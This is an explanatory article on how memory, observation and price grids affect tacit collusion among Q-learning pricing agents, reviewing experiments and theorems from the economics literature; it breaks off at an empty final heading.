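# How action sets, observation and memory shape coordination among learning agents

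## What does it mean for learning agents to coordinate against a third party?

Learning agents are computer programs that improve their choices by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. Firms use them to set prices, and researchers study them in simulated markets and simple repeated games. When several agents share a market or game, each one's reward depends on what the others do, and they sometimes settle into a pattern that gives all of them higher rewards than competing would.

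Whether coordination is welcome depends on who it harms. If two fishing fleets share a lake and each learns to leave some fish in it, both catch more over the years, and the people who buy the fish are better off than they would be with an empty lake. If two shops each learn to keep their prices high, both earn more, but their customers have to pay those higher prices.

In the second case, agents coordinate against a third party, raising their joint payoff at the expense of someone who is not a player in the game. When the agents are sellers, this is usually called collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the hazards that arise when AI systems interact, treats markets as the standard example because they rely on competition and work badly when sellers cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) raises the same concern about research on cooperation, noting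 that progress in making agents cooperate can harm those outside the cooperating group.

The two cases look much alike to the agents. Each agent does better today by taking more, but all of them do worse if all take more. Games with this structure are called social dilemmas, and *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) lists collusive pricing as one instance of learned cooperation in them. A pricing agent's reward is its own profit, and buyers enter only as a demand curve, so nothing in the reward distinguishes restraint that saves a lake from restraint that overcharges customers. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that one class of learning rules cannot sustain high prices, but also points out that spontaneous cooperation would be highly desirable in navigation, network routing and resource sharing. A safeguard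 that simply made agents worse at cooperating would therefore help against collusive pricing but be a bad idea in those other settings.

Competition law is hard to apply to learning agents because authorities mostly pursue explicit agreements, and agents that arrive at high prices by trial and error have made none. Tacit collusion occurs when competitors keep prices high without an agreement. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) define algorithmic collusion as tacit collusion by learning algorithms that were not programmed to collude. They also describe the best-known field evidence, which comes from German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted pricing software, while prices did not change at stations with no local rival.

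### Three choices that a designer makes

Someone decides what an agent can do and know before it starts learning. The action set is the list of actions open to the agent. In pricing, this is normally a grid with a set number of prices over a set range. Observation is what the agent sees of the others, and memory length is the number of past rounds it can use.

Observation and memory length together determine the agent's state, which is the information its next action can depend on. A seller might see every price that every seller charged in the last round, or only its own. An agent with memory length zero has no state. It learns one value for each price regardless of what happened before, so it cannot respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares three versions of one pricing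 agent. The first has no state. The second uses its own last price and the average price its rival has charged since the agent last moved. The third uses the rival's current price instead of that average.

### How Q-learning works

Most of the pricing experiments use Q-learning, a method that Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each action. An entry, written Q(s, a), is the agent's current estimate of the total profit it will earn, now and later, if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. After each round the agent revises the entry it has just used:

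new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the state that follows, and the last term is the highest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. If δ is 0.95, a unit of profit next round is worth 0.95 units now.

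In a hypothetical example, an entry is 5.60, the seller earns 0.30, and the best entry in the next row is 5.80. If δ is 0.95, the new experience is worth 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.80 = 5.81. If α is 0.15, the entry becomes 0.85 × 5.60 + 0.15 × 5.81, or about 5.63. The update changes no other entry in the table, which is the main reason the method is slow.

An agent that always chose the action with the highest entry would never find out about the other actions, so Q-learning needs random exploration. In each round the agent picks an action at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the one with the highest entry. In the standard pricing experiments, ε falls with each round as ε = e^(−βt), where t counts the rounds and β is a small number. With β at 0.000004, the agent still chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, but less than 2% of the time after a million.

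Q-learning provably finds the best policy, under suitable conditions, for a single agent in an environment that does not change. The proof does not carry over to games, because a rival that is also learning keeps changing the environment. Nothing guarantees that two such agents will settle on fixed policies, or that those policies will be good replies to each other, so researchers have to run the agents to see what happens.

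### The standard test market

The experiment that later work copies, varies and disputes comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, each with a unit cost of 1, and set prices at the same moment in every round. Demand follows the logit formula, in which customers divide themselves between the two products and buying nothing. With the baseline numbers filled in, seller 1 sells

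q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product. A seller that charges slightly more than its rival loses some of its customers and keeps the rest.

The two reference prices are the competitive price, 1.473, and the monopoly price, 1.925. The competitive price is the equilibrium of a single round, so if both sellers charge it, neither can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reports a profit per seller of 0.2229 at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price, a rise of 51%. Buyers pay 31% more per unit at the monopoly price, and the demand formula implies that total sales fall by about 23%.

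Each agent chooses among 15 equally spaced prices, from 1.428, just below the competitive price, to 1.970, just above the monopoly price. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so it has a one-round memory, and its discount factor is 0.95. Calvano and colleagues assume that each seller sees the other's price exactly, which they think is reasonable for online marketplaces where software can look up prices. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning parameters, and counted a session as finished once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions finished, taking between 400,000 and several million rounds.

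The sellers ended up charging well above the competitive price. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit, Calvano and colleagues found an average of about 85% in the setting they studied most closely (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), and between 70% and 90% over a grid of 10,000 combinations of the two parameters. In just over a quarter of the sessions, both sellers charged the same price every round. In the others, they settled on two different prices or moved through a short cycle of prices.

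The result depended heavily on how much the agents cared about the future. At a discount factor of 0.35, the figure dropped to 16%. That is close to nothing here, because neither anchor price lies exactly on the grid, and two sellers at the grid price just above the competitive one already score about 12%. So not every pair of Q-learners in this market would reach 85%.

That figure, however, is measured at the end of a very long process. Calvano and colleagues concede that even with rounds of a few minutes, convergence would take several years or more, though they add that profits begin to climb much earlier and that firms could train their agents beforehand. Den Boer and colleagues object more strongly. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after round 165 makes up less than 0.1% of its total discounted profit, so the high prices arrive far too late to matter for the sellers'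 stated objective. This is a fair objection to the claim that a firm would gain by adopting this algorithm, but buyers still pay the high prices whenever they arrive.

### Two scales for the same prices

The scale behind the 85% is the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Some papers apply the same idea to prices, which gives the price index:

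price index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The price index and the profit gain give different numbers for the same behaviour. If both sellers charge 1.699, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, the price index is 0.5 by construction. Each seller earns 0.304, so the profit gain is (0.304 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.7. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) explain in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that the measures differ because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out towards the monopoly price.

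The term "collusion index" can mean either a price index or a profit gain. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the Calvano market, trained 1,024 pairs of agents and reported a collusion index of 0.668. This is a price index, whereas the original 85% is a profit gain. It corresponds to an average price of about 1.775. Two sellers who both charged exactly that price would have a profit gain of about 0.86, so the replication agrees with the original.

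There are also real differences between replications. Eschenbaum and Meylahn, who do use profits, got an average gain of 0.65 with 15 prices and a fixed one million rounds of training, and 0.86 with 21 prices and two million rounds. Because they changed the number of prices and the training time together, the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Both scales measure outcomes, and sellers can score high without coordinating. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers who always picked at random from the 15 prices would earn 0.2799 each on average. That is a profit gain of about 0.5 without any learning, because most of the grid lies above the competitive price. Two sellers programmed to charge the monopoly price and ignore each other would score 1. For this reason, Calvano and colleagues reserve the word collusion for high prices that rest on a reward-punishment scheme, in which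 a seller that cuts its price loses more from its rival's response than it gained from the cut. Whether their agents learned such a scheme is disputed. Buyers are worse off either way, but a designer who wants to prevent the harm needs to know the cause, since a remedy aimed at retaliation won't fix a badly chosen grid.

### How the table grows

The three design choices also determine how much an agent has to learn. If there are m prices and n sellers, and each agent sees every seller's price and remembers the last k rounds, there are m^(nk) possible states. Each state needs one entry per price, so the agent's table has m^(nk+1) entries.

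| Prices (m) | Sellers (n) | Memory length (k) | States | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 225 | 3,375 |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | 3,375 | 50,625 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 50,625 | 759,375 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Adding one more round of memory multiplies the size of the baseline table by 225. Restricting observation shrinks the table. A seller that sees only its own last price has 15 states and 225 entries, however many rivals it faces.

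An agent with a larger table gets less experience with each entry from the same amount of exploration. With β at 0.000004, an agent makes about 250,000 random choices in total. That averages about 74 per entry in a table of 3,375 entries, but less than one in a table of 759,375. The effect shows up when Calvano and colleagues add sellers. The profit gain falls from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Economic theory also predicts a fall, because collusion is harder to sustain among more firms. But when the researchers let the three agents explore for longer and lowered the learning rate to match, the gain rose to nearly 75%, so part of the drop came from too little experience.

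The same confusion can arise with memory. Remembering a second round gives each agent more ways to respond to its rival's past actions, but it also leaves most of the table close to its starting values unless training increases to match. If prices are lower in an experiment with longer memory, the reason may be only that the agents had not finished learning.

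## How much memory do pricing agents need to coordinate?

One round of memory is enough for two sellers to keep prices high, and a very small game shows why. In the Calvano market, a strategy assigns a price to each of 225 states, and the number of possible pairs of strategies has 530 digits, too many to check. Den Boer and colleagues reduced the market to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price, without changing demand or costs. They could then compute every equilibrium.

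A seller's profit per round depends on both prices:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges the high price | R = 0.3375 | S = 0.1180 |
| Seller charges the low price | T = 0.3679 | P = 0.2229 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, with the usual letters. If neither seller has any memory, the low price earns more whatever the rival charges: 0.3679 instead of 0.3375 against a high price, and 0.2229 instead of 0.1180 against a low one. A seller also can't get its rival to reciprocate later by keeping its own price high, because the rival won't remember. Two memoryless sellers who understood the game would therefore both charge the low price. Simulated memoryless agents often charge high prices for a while anyway, which *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) traces to random-walk movements in their learning.

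### Sixteen strategies

With one round of memory, a seller faces one of four situations: both sellers charged the high price last round, only the rival charged the low price, only the seller itself did, or both did. A strategy specifies one of two prices for each situation, so there are 16 strategies and 256 pairs. Den Boer and colleagues checked all the pairs and found only three kinds of equilibrium. In each of them, both sellers use the same strategy.

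| Strategy | After both charged high | After only the rival cut | After only the seller cut | After both charged low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | low | low | low | low |
| Grim trigger | high | low | low | low |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | high | low | low | high |

Win-stay-lose-shift repeats the last price if that price earned R or T and switches if it earned S or P.

Whether the two strategies that start from high prices can hold depends on the discount factor δ. Against grim trigger, a seller that cuts its price earns T once and P for ever after. Keeping the high price is at least as good if

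R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.0304/0.1450 ≈ 0.21.

Against win-stay-lose-shift, the price cut leads to a single round in which both charge the low price, after which both go back up. Only two rounds differ, so the condition is

R + δR ≥ T + δP, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 0.0304/0.1146 ≈ 0.265.

Win-stay-lose-shift requires somewhat more patient sellers than grim trigger does, because its punishment lasts only one round. The usual discount factor of 0.95 is far above the threshold for either strategy. But win-stay-lose-shift lets sellers return to high prices after a defection. Under grim trigger, a single stray low price ends high prices for good, and agents that explore at random often set such prices. Den Boer and colleagues therefore regard win-stay-lose-shift as the only candidate if collusion has to survive a single defection.

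Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move, is not on the list because it is not a best reply to itself in every situation. After one price cut, two tit-for-tat sellers take turns undercutting each other and earn an average of about 0.243 a round. Either could earn more by ignoring the cut and charging the high price.

Always defect remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, so memory makes coordination possible but doesn't force it. Den Boer and colleagues call the collusive equilibria "pre-programmed" because they exist only thanks to the designer's choice of state, action set and exploration schedule. They use the term to criticize the claim that algorithms discover collusion on their own. For someone looking for safeguards, this is fairly good news, since in this game a designer can eliminate both collusive equilibria by removing the single round of memory.

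### Why exploration delays coordination

The thresholds above assume a rival that always follows its strategy. A Q-learning rival sometimes picks its price at random, which weakens the incentive to keep prices high in two ways. For two sellers who use win-stay-lose-shift with a discount factor of 0.95, a price cut without exploration gains 0.030 today and loses 0.109 next round, after discounting. If the rival chooses at random 29% of the time, it will sometimes charge the low price by accident, and a seller charging the high price then earns only 0.1180. This raises the average gain from charging the low price to 0.041. The rival's next price also depends less on what the seller did, so the discounted loss falls to 0.041 and the incentive to keep prices high disappears.

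Win-stay-lose-shift is not an equilibrium when agents choose at random more than about 29% of the time. Grim trigger remains an equilibrium up to about 52%. Den Boer and colleagues let this exploration rate decline as e^(−βt) with β = 0.0001, so it falls below 52% in round 6,633 and below 29% in round 12,308. Before round 6,633, neither strategy is an equilibrium, so the agents have nothing collusive to learn. In the simulations, pairs of agents began to play grim trigger only after round 6,633, and almost none played win-stay-lose-shift before round 12,308.

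A theorem in the same paper extends the point to any number of prices. If the sellers explore often enough, the only equilibrium has both of them ignoring the past. With the baseline demand and 15 prices, a seller's best reply to a rival that chooses entirely at random is to charge 1.583 in every state.

Even after round 12,308, the agents need luck to coordinate. Each must learn that the high price is the better choice after a round in which both charged it. Most pairs are playing always defect by then, so both charge the high price only if they explore in the same round and both happen to pick it. The chance of this is 2.1% per round at round 12,308 and less than 0.01% by round 40,000. The two agents also have to learn at about the same time. If one learns much earlier, the other undercuts it, and the low profit lowers its estimate of the high price's value again.

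Of 1,000 runs, 41% ended with both agents playing win-stay-lose-shift, 3.6% with both playing always defect and 2.4% with both playing grim trigger. The remaining 53% or so ended in strategy pairs that are not equilibria. But both agents were charging the high price about 75% of the time at the end, so a good part of the high pricing occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

These agents learned to play win-stay-lose-shift against each other in two out of five runs, more than ten times as often as they learned always defect, even though this is only one of 256 strategy pairs. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the agents do not systematically learn to collude, which is right if "systematically" means nearly always.

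### What the folk theorems prove

Sellers with longer memories can keep up more elaborate arrangements. For example, two sellers could repeat a three-round cycle in which both charge the high price for two rounds and then seller 1 undercuts for one. Seller 1 would average 0.348 and seller 2 would average 0.264, both more than the 0.2229 they would earn by competing. Two rounds of memory are enough to follow this pattern, but one is not, because after a round at the high price neither seller would know whether the undercut was due.

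The folk theorem shows that if players see every action, remember everything and are patient enough, almost any feasible combination of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the two-price game that lowest payoff is 0.2229, since a seller can always earn that much by charging the low price.

Q-learners cannot remember every past round because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, the set of states would keep growing. But Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian proved in 2016 that players with bounded memory can still reach almost all the same equilibrium payoffs. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) restates their theorem in a form suited to learning agents. For any margin of error, sufficiently patient players can come within that margin of any combination of payoffs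 above the floor, in an equilibrium that requires only a finite length of memory.

The theorem does not specify the memory length, which can differ from one combination of payoffs to the next. Outcomes barely better than competition and the monopoly outcome are both equilibria, so the theorem doesn't help predict where a given pair of agents will end up.

Agents may not find an equilibrium even if one exists. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if Q-learners start close enough to one of these equilibria and learn in small enough steps, the probability that they keep playing it forever can be made as close to 1 as desired. The agents may even have different memory lengths. The proof does not give the probability that agents will reach an equilibrium if they start from ordinary Q-tables and explore widely. The result would matter most for firms that train agents in a simulator before deploying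 them, because agents that had learned to coordinate in training would tend to continue.

The folk theorems require patient agents, meaning a discount factor close to 1. But in den Boer and colleagues' two-price simulations, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1. This may be because the long-run values in the table become too large for the agents' estimates to reach before exploration fades. However, the collusive equilibria still disappeared when exploration faded ten times more slowly.

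### What the agent remembers can matter more than how much

Memory length is a crude measure, because two states of the same size can hold very different information. Possnig (2024) compares such states mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*. In his model, two firms observe the same state and choose how much to produce. The price falls as total output rises, with some random noise. Each firm's algorithm estimates the value of each choice and gradually moves its policy towards the best one.

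If the state is empty, the firms learn the competitive outcome with certainty. Possnig then considers two states that each take only two values, A and B.

A last-price state has the value A if the last price was below some cutoff and B if it was above. Firms with this state can still learn the competitive outcome. In the family of markets studied, that outcome is also the only equilibrium in which both firms behave alike.

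With a direction-switching state, a low price switches the state between A and B, and a high price leaves it unchanged. Under suitable market conditions, and if the firms are patient enough, the algorithms will never settle on the competitive outcome. Instead, there is a collusive equilibrium in which both firms produce little in state A and a lot in state B. A low price in state A suggests that a firm produced too much, so the firms move to B and increase output. The resulting low price returns them to A.

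The difference comes from how each firm reacts to small changes in the other's output. Near the competitive outcome, the agents drift away if

|b + δ · (P′_AB + P′_BA)/ω · u₂/u₁₁| > 1.

Here b, which lies between −1 and 0, is a firm's reaction when it considers only today's profit. P′_AB and P′_BA are the rates at which extra output changes the chances of moving from A to B and from B to A. The remaining terms convert those chances into profit. Of these, u₂ is the effect of the rival's output on the firm's profit, u₁₁ is the curvature of that profit in the firm's own output, and ω is a positive scaling term.

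With the last-price state, the probability of moving to A next is the same from A as from B. Extra output therefore raises one switching probability by as much as it lowers the other. These changes sum to zero, so only b remains and the competitive outcome is stable. With the direction-switching state, extra output makes a low price more likely, and a low price causes a switch from either state. Both switching probabilities therefore rise, and their combined increase can be large enough to push the agents away from the competitive outcome.

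One round of memory was enough in the two-price game because each seller saw both prices and could tell a rival's price cut from a round of joint punishment. A single noisy market price is low in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The direction-switching state provides the information needed to tell them apart. If the cutoff is the same in A and B, the state records whether the number of low prices since the start is odd or even, so this one bit depends on the whole price history. A rule that limited agents to one round of history would achieve little if it allowed a running summary like this.

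Possnig's results hold for algorithms that estimate values accurately in the long run. He shows only that firms learn the collusive equilibrium with positive probability when it is stable. In *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), he extends the analysis to firms that set prices and uses it to evaluate limits on the data that pricing algorithms may take as input.

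### Does remembering more rounds raise prices?

Testing longer memory properly in the Calvano market takes much more training, because the agent has a larger table to learn. An agent that remembers two rounds instead of one would need about 56 million random choices to try each entry as often as in the baseline. Exploration would take about 225 million rounds to fall to the level the baseline reaches after one million.

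Den Boer and colleagues' two-price game shows how large the learning effect can be by itself. They kept memory at one round and varied only the speed at which exploration faded:

| Random choices per agent (approximate) | Runs ending in grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 55% |

The agents had the same strategies available in every row, so the whole difference comes from training. The figures also level off, which suggests that a fair test of memory would be to train agents at each memory length until more exploration makes no difference, then compare the levels they reach.

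Too little learning does not always lower prices, either. On the Calvano grid, random choices give a profit gain of about 0.5, and too little learning moves results towards that value from above or below.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (2026), prices rise when agents have a richer state. Two firms with no state settle on a price of 0.15, the more profitable of the one-round game's equilibria. Prices rise above any one-round equilibrium price as a parameter K grows, and in one example both firms end up near 0.35. K appears to be the length of the history the agents use. This fits the view that memory gives agents new strategies, but a rise in price does not prove that the agents punish price cuts.

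### Unequal memory in a market where sellers take turns

Competing firms may well run software with different memory lengths. Siegieda tested this case in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, using a market from Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021).

In Klein's market, two sellers offer identical products at zero cost and take turns changing their prices, so each price holds for two rounds. They choose from seven prices: 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. The cheaper seller serves every customer and sells 1 − p units at price p. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the market. The monopoly price is 1/2, which gives each seller a profit of 0.125 per round when both charge it. Calvano and colleagues doubt that holding prices for two rounds is realistic, because software can change prices very quickly, and they note that it may itself make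 coordination easier.

Taking turns also changes what a round of memory contains. The rival's last price is still in force when a seller moves, so an agent needs one round of memory to see the price it is about to compete against. Siegieda's agent with two rounds of memory sees the rival's last price and its own last price, a pair that counts as one round in the Calvano market.

Siegieda ran 1,000 simulations of each of three set-ups introduced in an earlier paper by Siegieda and Zawisza. Each run lasted 500,000 rounds, and the results describe the last 50,000. The bottom row of the table shows the average of the lower of the two prices, which is the one buyers pay. It is calculated from the averages Siegieda gives for each group of runs.

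| Outcome | One round against none | One round against one | One round against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/6 | 74.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 1/3 | 16.4% | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 (monopoly) | 8.4% | 25.2% | 51.2% |
| Fixed price of 2/3 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Price cycles | 0% | 29.5% | 5.0% |
| Average lower price | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

In a price cycle, sellers take turns undercutting each other until one jumps back to a high price and the cycle restarts. Klein found that cycles became more common when sellers had more prices to choose from. Buyers pay only the lower posted price, which averages 0.30 in the cycles of the equal-memory set-up, so they do slightly better there than at a fixed price of 1/3 and much better than at the monopoly price. Siegieda considers these cycles severely harmful to consumers because posted prices average about 0.46, close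 to the monopoly price, but that average includes the higher price, at which nobody buys.

Giving one agent a second round of memory nearly eliminated the cycles and doubled the share of runs at the monopoly price. Slow learning probably doesn't explain this. The extra memory expands the table from 49 entries to 343, but each agent makes about 18,000 random choices, or 53 per entry, not far below the 74 in Calvano and colleagues' baseline.

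Siegieda's main conclusion is that unequal memory stabilises collusion. The experiment does not establish this, because it has no set-up in which both agents have two rounds of memory, and none in which both have zero. From left to right in the table, the market's total memory rises, and so does the price that buyers pay. The higher prices may therefore be due to the increase in total memory rather than to the inequality.

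The set-up with a memoryless agent fits the conclusion especially badly. The market was stable in the sense that every run ended at a fixed price. Siegieda writes that prices were higher there than with equal memory, but the paper's own figures show they were lower. Nearly three-quarters of the runs ended at 1/6, which is an equilibrium of the one-round game because a seller could only undercut it by charging zero and would lose all its customers by charging more. That makes it a competitive price by the ordinary one-round standard. Siegieda calls it slightly collusive because each seller earns 0.069, against 0.061 in the most competitive cycle that theory predicts for this market.

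In the abstract of a talk, *Oligopolistyczna zmowa cenowa przy użyciu algorytmu Q-learning* (2026), Siegieda warns that firms may enter a "memory arms race". A seller facing a rival with one round of memory does have an incentive to add memory, since going from none to one round would raise its average profit from about 0.081 to 0.109. But its rival would gain just as much. The agent with more memory earned clearly more than its rival only in the cycles of the one-against-two set-up, with 0.132 against 0.059. These cycles made up 5% of that set-up's runs.

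The same abstract reports that unequal memory brought more runs to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither seller could gain by changing its strategy alone. Siegieda's test for this compares the price an agent charges with the best price according to that agent's own table, so an agent with mistaken estimates can pass. This matters for the 258 runs in which a memoryless agent and its rival settled at 1/3 or above, because the agent with memory had reason to undercut those prices. At a price of 1/3, each seller earns 0.111, but the agent with memory could earn 0.139 by dropping to 1/6. The memoryless agent could not see the cut and could respond only by slowly relearning the value of its own price.

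## Why do agents with no memory still charge high prices?

If high prices always depended on punishment, removing memory would restore competition, because stateless agents cannot punish a price cut. Calvano and colleagues found that removing memory nearly restores competition in their market. Their stateless agents had profit gains only slightly above the 12% or so that the spacing of the price grid can produce by itself.

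Other agents that cannot punish have earned much higher profits. *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) reports collusive behaviour among Q-learners that choose how much to produce, in a market with no punishment and no communication. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found high prices with a different learning rule. These outcomes result from how agents estimate the value of prices they rarely charge.

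### A price cut that neither seller tries

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) models a market in which undercutting is very profitable. Two sellers offer the same product at a unit cost of 2. Buyers purchase one unit per round from the cheaper seller if its price is no higher than 10, and sellers with equal prices split the sale. Each seller chooses from 100 prices between 0.01 and 10. The monopoly price is 10, and the two competitive prices available are 2.03 and 2.13.

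The agents are stateless, have a discount factor of zero and never choose at random. They try different prices because every price starts with an estimated profit between 10 and 20, which is more than a monopolist could earn, so each price looks attractive until the agent has charged it for a while.

In all 100 runs, prices stopped changing by round 4,600. The median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. If both sellers picked prices at random from the grid, buyers would pay only about 3.3 on average, so the grid's range doesn't explain the high prices.

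When both sellers charge 8.34, each earns half of 6.34, or 3.17. By cutting its price one step to 8.24, a seller could take the whole market and earn 6.24. But it may have charged 8.24 earlier, when its rival was cheaper, and sold nothing. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Asker and colleagues used, fifteen such rounds lower its estimate for 8.24 from 15 to 3.1, just below what it now earns at 8.34. The seller updates only the estimate for the price it charges, so it never learns that 8.24 would now earn more.

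Two sellers stay at a shared price only if each seller's half of the profit is at least as high as its estimates for all the other prices. This condition is much easier to meet at a price of 8, where each earns 3, than at a price of 3, where each earns 0.5. The sellers are therefore more likely to stay at high prices, even though neither is trying to keep prices high.

A stateless agent in the Calvano market explores far more. With the baseline exploration schedule, it would try each of its 15 prices at random nearly 17,000 times. This may be why prices there ended up much lower, although the two markets also differ in other ways.

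### How two sellers' estimates move together

Agents that explore at random can still return to high prices repeatedly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. The agents explore independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together.

The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma with a parameter g between 1 and 2. In pricing terms, each seller earns 2g if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 2 + g and the other earns g. With g at 1.8, these profits are 3.6, 2, 3.8 and 1.8, so a seller earns 0.2 more by charging the low price, whatever the rival does.

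The hypothetical trace below uses a discount factor of zero and a learning rate of 0.5, so each new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the latest profit. Both sellers start with a higher estimate for the high price. In round 1, seller 1 tries the low price at random. After that, each seller charges whichever price has the higher estimate.

| Round | Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges | Profits (1, 2) | Seller 1's estimates (high, low) | Seller 2's estimates (high, low) |
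|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 3.60, 3.50 | 3.60, 3.50 |
| 1 | low (trial) | high | 3.8, 1.8 | 3.60, 3.65 | 2.70, 3.50 |
| 2 | low | low | 2, 2 | 3.60, 2.83 | 2.70, 2.75 |
| 3 | high | low | 1.8, 3.8 | 2.70, 2.83 | 2.70, 3.28 |
| 4 | low | low | 2, 2 | 2.70, 2.41 | 2.70, 2.64 |
| 5 | high | high | 3.6, 3.6 | 3.15, 2.41 | 3.15, 2.64 |

The trial pays off at first, and seller 1 switches to the low price. Seller 2 has just lost money at the high price, so it switches too. Both now earn only 2, and their estimates for the low price drop. By round 5 both prefer the high price again, and their estimates for it climb back towards 3.6.

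Neither seller has seen the other's price, although the episode looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. Each has in effect compared the profit when both charge high with the profit when both charge low, because those rounds dominate its estimates. A correct comparison would hold the rival's price fixed and show that the low price earns more. The episode also makes the high price harder to abandon than before. Once the estimates for it have recovered, seller 1 would need three more separate trials of the low price before switching again.

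Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this pattern can last indefinitely if the agents start with equal estimates, learn in very small steps and choose at random less often than

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The threshold is 67% when g is 1.8 and 18% when g is 1.2. Above it, both sellers always learn to prefer the low price, while below it the outcome depends on their starting estimates. If they reach the high-price pattern with g at 1.8 and a random choice in 10% of rounds, then according to the formula they prefer the high price about 99% of the time.

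These predictions are less reliable when learning steps are larger. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao simulated the same game with a learning rate of 0.05. The theory predicts that less exploration makes high prices more common, but reducing random choices from 10% to 0.001% of rounds made them rarer whenever g was 1.6 or less. The theory also predicts that the discount factor has no effect, but lowering it from 0.99 to 0.01 made high prices substantially rarer over the same range of g. Xu and Zhao attribute the discrepancies to the theory's assumption that the two sellers have equal estimates. In actual trials the estimates diverge, and once they have done so and both sellers prefer the low price, the sellers have difficulty moving away from it.

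### Learning about prices not charged

Counterfactual updating removes the mistaken comparison. After each round, the agent works out what every price would have earned against its rival's actual price and revises all its estimates. In the two-price trace, each update would move the low-price estimate towards a level 0.2 above the high-price estimate. Both sellers would switch to the low price after one round and stay there.

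Asker and colleagues tested this in their 100-price market, along with a version that requires much less information:

| Updating rule | What the agent needs to know | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price charged | Its own profit | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| Counterfactual, exact | The rival's price, demand and its own cost | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Counterfactual, using downward-sloping demand | Its own sales and cost | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

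With exact counterfactual updating, all 100 runs reached a competitive price after about 105 rounds. The version in the bottom row assumes only that a higher price never increases sales. If a seller charges 6 and sells nothing, it can infer that it would also have sold nothing at 7 or 8, so it lowers those estimates too. If it sells at 6, it would have sold at least as much at 5, which sets a minimum for its estimate at 5. This inference eliminates most of the overpricing without showing the seller its rival's price.

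More random exploration lowered prices only a little. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) let agents experiment for twice as long as the original runs took to settle, then stopped the experiments and waited for prices to stabilise. Adding sellers lowered prices more. With five sellers, prices stayed close to the competitive level even though each agent updated its estimate only for the price it charged.

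Counterfactual updating also changed the outcome when Asker and colleagues replicated Waltman and Kaymak's market, so its effect is not limited to price setting. But it does not always increase competition. Xu and Zhao cite an experiment by Decarolis and colleagues in which it made bidding less competitive among three unequal bidders in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. That auction has several equilibria, and better estimates don't guarantee that agents will choose the one that is best for the seller.

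### Competitive in the end, but when?

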